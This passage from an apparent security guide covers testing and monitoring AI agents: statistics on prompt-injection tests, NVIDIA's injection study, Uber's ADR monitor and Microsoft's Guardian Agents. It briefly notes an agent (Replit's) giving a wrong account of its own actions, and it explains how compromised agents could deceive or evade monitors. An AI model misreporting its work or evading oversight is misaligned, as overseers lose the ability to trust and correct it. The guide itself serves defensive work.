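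The criteria differ because the controls fail in different ways. The payment system applies a fixed rule, so a single wrongly accepted request reveals a fault that a developer has to fix. The reader's output varies from run to run, so the team has to estimate a failure rate. The clerk is tested on only a small number of payments. If the clerk catches 18 of 20 planted payments, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 68% to 99%, so the company should combine results over several quarters before it relies on them.

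In the test with the agent's own credentials, the team assumes that an attacker already controls the agent, then uses those credentials to find out what the attacker could do. The test doesn't involve the model and takes an afternoon. It gives a more definite answer than testing the agent with malicious emails, however many the team sends.

The company also needs a pass criterion for ordinary work, because an agent that sent every invoice to a person would resist all these attacks but be useless. The invented company could require the reader to handle at least 190 of 200 normal invoices correctly with all the controls switched on.

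Testers should record the model version, standing instructions, tool versions and memory contents for each run. Baek and colleagues list incomplete records of an agent's state among the reasons researchers have trouble comparing and repeating security tests.

### How much a clean result proves

An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts, as calculated earlier. With 300 attempts, the chance rises to 95% (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

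By the same calculation, if the true success rate were 1%, all 300 attacks would fail only about 5% of the time. If they do all fail, the team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%, but not that it is zero. For *n* tests without a success, the upper bound is roughly 3/*n*. One success in 300 would raise that bound to about 1.6%.

A bound of 1% isn't very reassuring for a mailbox that anyone can write to. To keep an outsider who sends 200 emails below a 5% chance of success, the true rate would have to be under about 0.026%. To show this, the team would need about 11,700 tests without a successful attack. Limiting what an attacker can gain by deceiving the reader usually takes less work.

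Even these figures are too optimistic if the tests resemble one another. Suppose the team's 300 tests consist of 60 emails, each run five times. If the agent always responds to a given email the same way, the team has really run only 60 tests, and the upper bound is about 5%.

The success rate can also change over time. An attacker who sees one email fail will adapt the next, as Nasr, Carlini and colleagues did when they defeated most of the defences they tested. The rate can also change suddenly if the provider updates the model. A result like "no successes in 300" therefore applies only to those attacks on that version of the agent. After the developers fix a weakness, the team should test the fix with new emails, because it may only block the old ones.

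### NVIDIA's test of a research assistant

Ghosh and colleagues used their format to test the AI-Q Research Assistant, an agent made by NVIDIA, the chip company where most of them work. A user gives the agent documents and a question. The agent searches the documents and the web, summarises what it finds, refines the summary with further searches and writes a report.

To attack this agent through a document, a tester would normally have to write one that the search selects. If the attack failed, the tester might not know whether the agent had resisted the attack or the search had missed the document. Ghosh and colleagues avoided this problem by inserting the attack text directly into the search results, then looked for its effects at three later stages. The invented company could similarly replace the reader's output with a false value to see whether the payment system rejects it, without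 first having to write an email that deceives the reader.

The researchers wrote 22 scenarios, such as adding a phishing link to a report or planting false figures in a financial analysis. They prepared 21 attacks for each scenario and ran every attack five times, for a total of 2,310 runs. In 19 of the 22 scenarios, at least one attack succeeded.

They scored the risk from 0 to 1. For attacks hidden in search results, the average fell from 0.38 in the first summary to 0.17 in the final report, because later stages dropped much of the planted text. For harmful requests from the user, the average rose from 0.42 to 0.44. A company that scored only the final report would not have seen at which stage the agent stopped an attack.

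The researchers then told the agent to leave out links and phrases unrelated to the topic. In the few scenarios where they tried this, average risk fell by about half, but at least one attack in each scenario still succeeded completely. A persistent attacker needs only one success, so a company should report the worst result next to the average. In a separate test with 2,200 harmful requests from users, stricter instructions and a small screening model together reduced the share of requests that succeeded from 24.0% to 3.7%.

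A language model scored many of the runs in the main test. On 99 reports that people also scored, it gave the same risk score as they did 76.8% of the time, a lower one 14.1% of the time and a higher one 9.1% of the time. Errors this common hardly affect a comparison of 24.0% with 3.7%, but they rule out any claim that fewer than 1% of attacks succeed. The accounts-payable team doesn't need a language model to score most of its tests, because ordinary software can compare the amount the reader returned with the correct one.

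NVIDIA was testing its own product, though it published the records of more than 10,000 runs. The agent's tools could only search and read, so the study provides no evidence about agents that make payments or change records. In the main test, the researchers did not measure how much the new instructions reduced the agent's usefulness.

### Detecting attacks at Uber

No team can test everything an agent will read after launch, so companies also monitor running agents. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes Agentic AI Detection and Response, a monitoring system that the ride-hailing company Uber had run for more than ten months. The system covers over 7,200 computers and more than 10,000 agent sessions a day.

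Ordinary security software may record that a program read a file, but not what the user had asked for. ADR collects the logs that programming agents such as Claude Code and Cursor keep on employees' laptops. It uses them to reconstruct the user's request, the agent's written reasoning and each use of a tool. An analyst can then see, for example, that an employee asked for a summary of a support ticket but the agent read private login keys.

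One language model quickly screens every session. Suspicious sessions go to a second model, which can look up a tool's source code, known attack methods and company policy. Analysts review any sessions the second model also flags.

| Test | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| ADR-Bench, which Li and colleagues built | 28 of 42 | 0 in 260 harmless tasks |
| AgentDojo, the public set of prompt injection tests | 38 of 38 | 3 in 55 harmless tasks |

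In daily use, analysts judged 34% of alerts to be real problems and 49% to be false alarms. The other 17% were correct but harmless, mostly because Uber's own security staff were testing its defences. The difference from the benchmark is less surprising than it looks, because finding no false alarms in 260 tasks supports only an upper bound of about 1.1% on the false alarm rate. With 10,000 daily sessions, a rate of 1.1% would still produce more than 100 false alarms a day.

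ADR caught only one of the five attacks in ADR-Bench that abused an agent's permissions. Five cases are too few for a reliable rate, but the weakness is plausible, because an agent misusing its legitimate access can look much like one doing its job. The quick check also let some attacks through. When Li and colleagues sent every session straight to the second model, detection rose from 67% to about 80%, but this produced two false alarms and raised costs by 29%. The figures from daily use don't show how many attacks ADR missed, because analysts labelled only the sessions it flagged.

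Most of the real problems were passwords and keys that had left the company by accident. ADR often reported them too late to prevent the exposure. Uber therefore added a simple filter that looks for text shaped like a password or key and blocks the prompt before it reaches the agent. Of the 212 items it flagged, 206 were real secrets. The filter works well for secrets with a recognisable pattern, but it would not catch a false claim about a bank account.

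Most of the researchers worked at Uber, and they designed both the system and the benchmark on which it did best against its competitors. They have published the benchmark and much of the code, so others can check the benchmark results but not the results from Uber's own network.

### Why most alarms are false

As with the agent's fraud warnings, most of a detector's alarms are false when attacks are rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company has 10,000 agent sessions a day and one of them is an attack. Its detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions. On an average day, that gives

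false alarms = 9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100

real alarms = 1 × 0.90 = 0.9

Analysts would see more than 100 false alarms for each real one. Checking the false alarms would take almost 17 hours a day at ten minutes each.

Uber keeps the number of false alarms manageable by choosing settings that produce fewer of them but miss more attacks. At a smaller company with 200 sessions a day, the same detector would raise only two false alarms daily for the accounts-payable agent, and someone could check both in 20 minutes.

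If an agent is refused something it never needs, such as a payroll file, that is often better evidence of a problem than a flag from a monitoring model. A refused payment is weaker evidence, because several genuine invoices a day exceed their purchase orders and are refused too.

### Agents that monitor other agents

On 19 October 2026, Microsoft announced Guardian Agents, which supervise a company's other AI agents. TechRadar relays the argument for them, that agents work faster than any person could follow. The number of agents is also growing. Microsoft (2026) reports that organisations have registered more than 50 million agents in its management product, Agent 365, since May, though some may not be in use.

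Riley (2026), in *Microsoft targets the 'agentic insider' with new controls for rogue AI agents*, describes a system that gives each agent a risk score, which rises when the agent's behaviour drifts from what its user or company intended. As the score rises, the system may first restrict the agent to read-only access. It can then hold important actions for human approval, and finally isolate or stop the agent. A change in the score also prompts the Guardian Agents to investigate, and they can recommend or apply these limits. People keep control of objectives and consequential decisions, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions* (2026).

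It is less clear how much of this customers can use today. Guardian Agents extend Project Perception, Microsoft's system of security agents. Microsoft (2026) renamed it Microsoft Perception and announced its general release on 17 November. Business Standard's *Microsoft Perception joins AI cybersecurity push by OpenAI, Anthropic, more* lists four released agents for defenders, none of them called a Guardian Agent. They sort alerts, investigate attacks, write detection rules and supply information about threats. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Microsoft Takes Perception Agentic Security Platform Out of Preview* that a reconnaissance agent is also available, but that integrations and a function for shielding vulnerabilities are still in preview. Buyers who want the functions announced in October should ask Microsoft for the release status of each one.

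A monitor built on the same model as the agent it watches may share that agent's weaknesses. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 5% of malicious emails deceive an agent and that its monitor misses 10% of attacks. If the two fail independently, 0.5% of the emails get past both. But if the monitor uses the same model and reads the same email, it might miss 80% of the attacks that deceive the agent, and 4% of the emails would get past both.

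A company can reduce this overlap by giving the monitor different evidence, such as the payment system's log instead of the supplier's email, or by using a model from another developer. Ghosh and colleagues chose a judge from a different model family for this reason, but they did not test how much it helped. Models from different developers may still share weaknesses. Li and colleagues list attackers' attempts to influence the detector itself as one of the risks to ADR.

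Riley reports that Microsoft runs its monitoring outside the closed environment where an agent works, so a compromised agent can't switch it off. This protects the monitor from tampering, but the agent could still avoid detection by deceiving it.

A monitor that can stop agents also gives outsiders a new target. Someone who couldn't steal from the invented company might still send emails that make its agent look compromised, so that the monitor blocks payments on the last day of the month. The Australian Signals Directorate's advice to let agents take only reversible actions on their own therefore applies to the monitor too.

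### Responding to an incident

Suppose a supplier reports receiving £420 for an invoice of £4,200, and staff find that the reader has been returning some wrong amounts since its model changed 12 working days ago. Nobody knows yet whether someone is attacking the agent or the new model just makes more mistakes, but the first steps are the same in either case.

The company starts by pausing the agent and withdrawing its credentials. Staff have to disable the agent's identity in the system that issues its access tokens, because the redesigned agent receives a new token for each payment and cancelling the current one isn't enough. They also have to replace any other passwords or keys the agent could have read. They hold the payments still in the queue. The finance manager and the clerk can keep working because the agent has its own identity.

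Before anyone repairs or restarts the agent, the security team copies the evidence, including the prompts, the model's outputs, the tools' results, any stored notes and the screens on which the clerk based each approval. The team can't count on recreating these later, since the agent may respond differently to the same invoice. If an outside provider hosts the model, the company should immediately ask the provider to keep its own logs. Uber keeps its agents' records for 13 months, removes secrets from them where it can and lets only security staff read them. An accounts-payable agent's records need similar protection because they contain suppliers' bank details.

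The next job is to undo the damage, starting from the first wrong output rather than the day someone noticed it. Twelve days at 200 invoices a day means 2,400 payments to recheck. Software can compare each payment with its purchase order, and staff can then examine those that don't match. They should work from the payment system's log because the agent's account of its actions may be wrong, as Lemkin discovered with Replit's agent. If the agent keeps notes, staff also have to delete any based on false information.

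Finally, the company has to tell everyone who relied on the agent's output. The treasurer may have planned around two weekly totals that were too low, and buyers may have disputed invoices that were correct. The message should give the dates, the kind of output affected and the decisions to check again, and ask people to warn anyone they gave the figures to. When the agent is back in use, the company should send a second message explaining which tasks the team has retested.

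The company should practise all this before it needs to. A rehearsal might show, for example, that nobody has decided who would type in the day's invoices by hand.

### Events that reopen the threat model

Ghosh and colleagues warn that changes to an agent's model, tools or code can make a risk assessment out of date soon after the team finishes it. The table gives invented examples of events that should prompt the team to revisit its threat model.

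| Event | Example | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model version or standing instructions | The provider replaces the model behind the reader | All tests of the reader, including ordinary invoices |
| New or updated tool | A developer adds a tool that can open any file | The map and the tests with the agent's credentials |
| New permission or higher limit | The limit per payment rises from £5,000 to £10,000 | The tests of that limit and the estimate of the largest loss |
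| New source of text, including memory | The agent starts reading suppliers' chat messages | The list of people who can influence the agent, and the tests with planted text |
| Change in how people use the output | A second manager starts using the weekly total | The map of who relies on what, and the tests of those people |
| Incident, near miss or failed test | The clerk catches a false account that other checks missed | The entry for that threat and for any similar ones |
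| Newly published attack | Researchers deceive an agent that also reads invoices | The same attack on a test copy of the company's agent |

Uber's team keeps its detector's models and prompts at fixed versions and reruns its benchmarks before changing either. Customers of a hosted model can ask the provider for a fixed version and for notice before withdrawing it. Rerunning tests will reveal a large change but can easily miss a small one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2%, a team would need about 2,300 independent runs of each version.

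Some changes go unreported, such as when a clerk gradually starts skipping phone calls. So the team should also review the threat model on fixed dates, perhaps twice a year.

### A checklist for the reviewer

The reviewer should be someone who didn't build the agent or write its threat model. A good start is to pick one threat at random and follow it from the map to the control, the test and the latest result. The reviewer can then check the following:

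- The map matches the agent's current tools, permissions and sources of text.
- The map includes everyone who acts on the agent's output, even those who approve nothing.
- Every threat has an owner, and either a test or a recorded reason for not having one.
- The team set each pass criterion before it ran the test.
- Results include the number of different attacks, the number of runs, the worst outcome and whether the testers could adapt.
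- Testers have tried forbidden actions with the agent's real credentials, without going through the model.
- Tests of the people who approve actions used realistic cases, and the results count what they missed.
- The agent still does its ordinary work with all the controls switched on.
- Analysts have enough time to investigate a normal day's alarms.
- Any monitoring agent uses some evidence that the monitored agent can't influence.
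- Staff have practised stopping the agent, reversing its actions and warning the people who rely on it.
- Someone with the authority to do so has accepted each remaining risk, and has set a date for reconsidering it.
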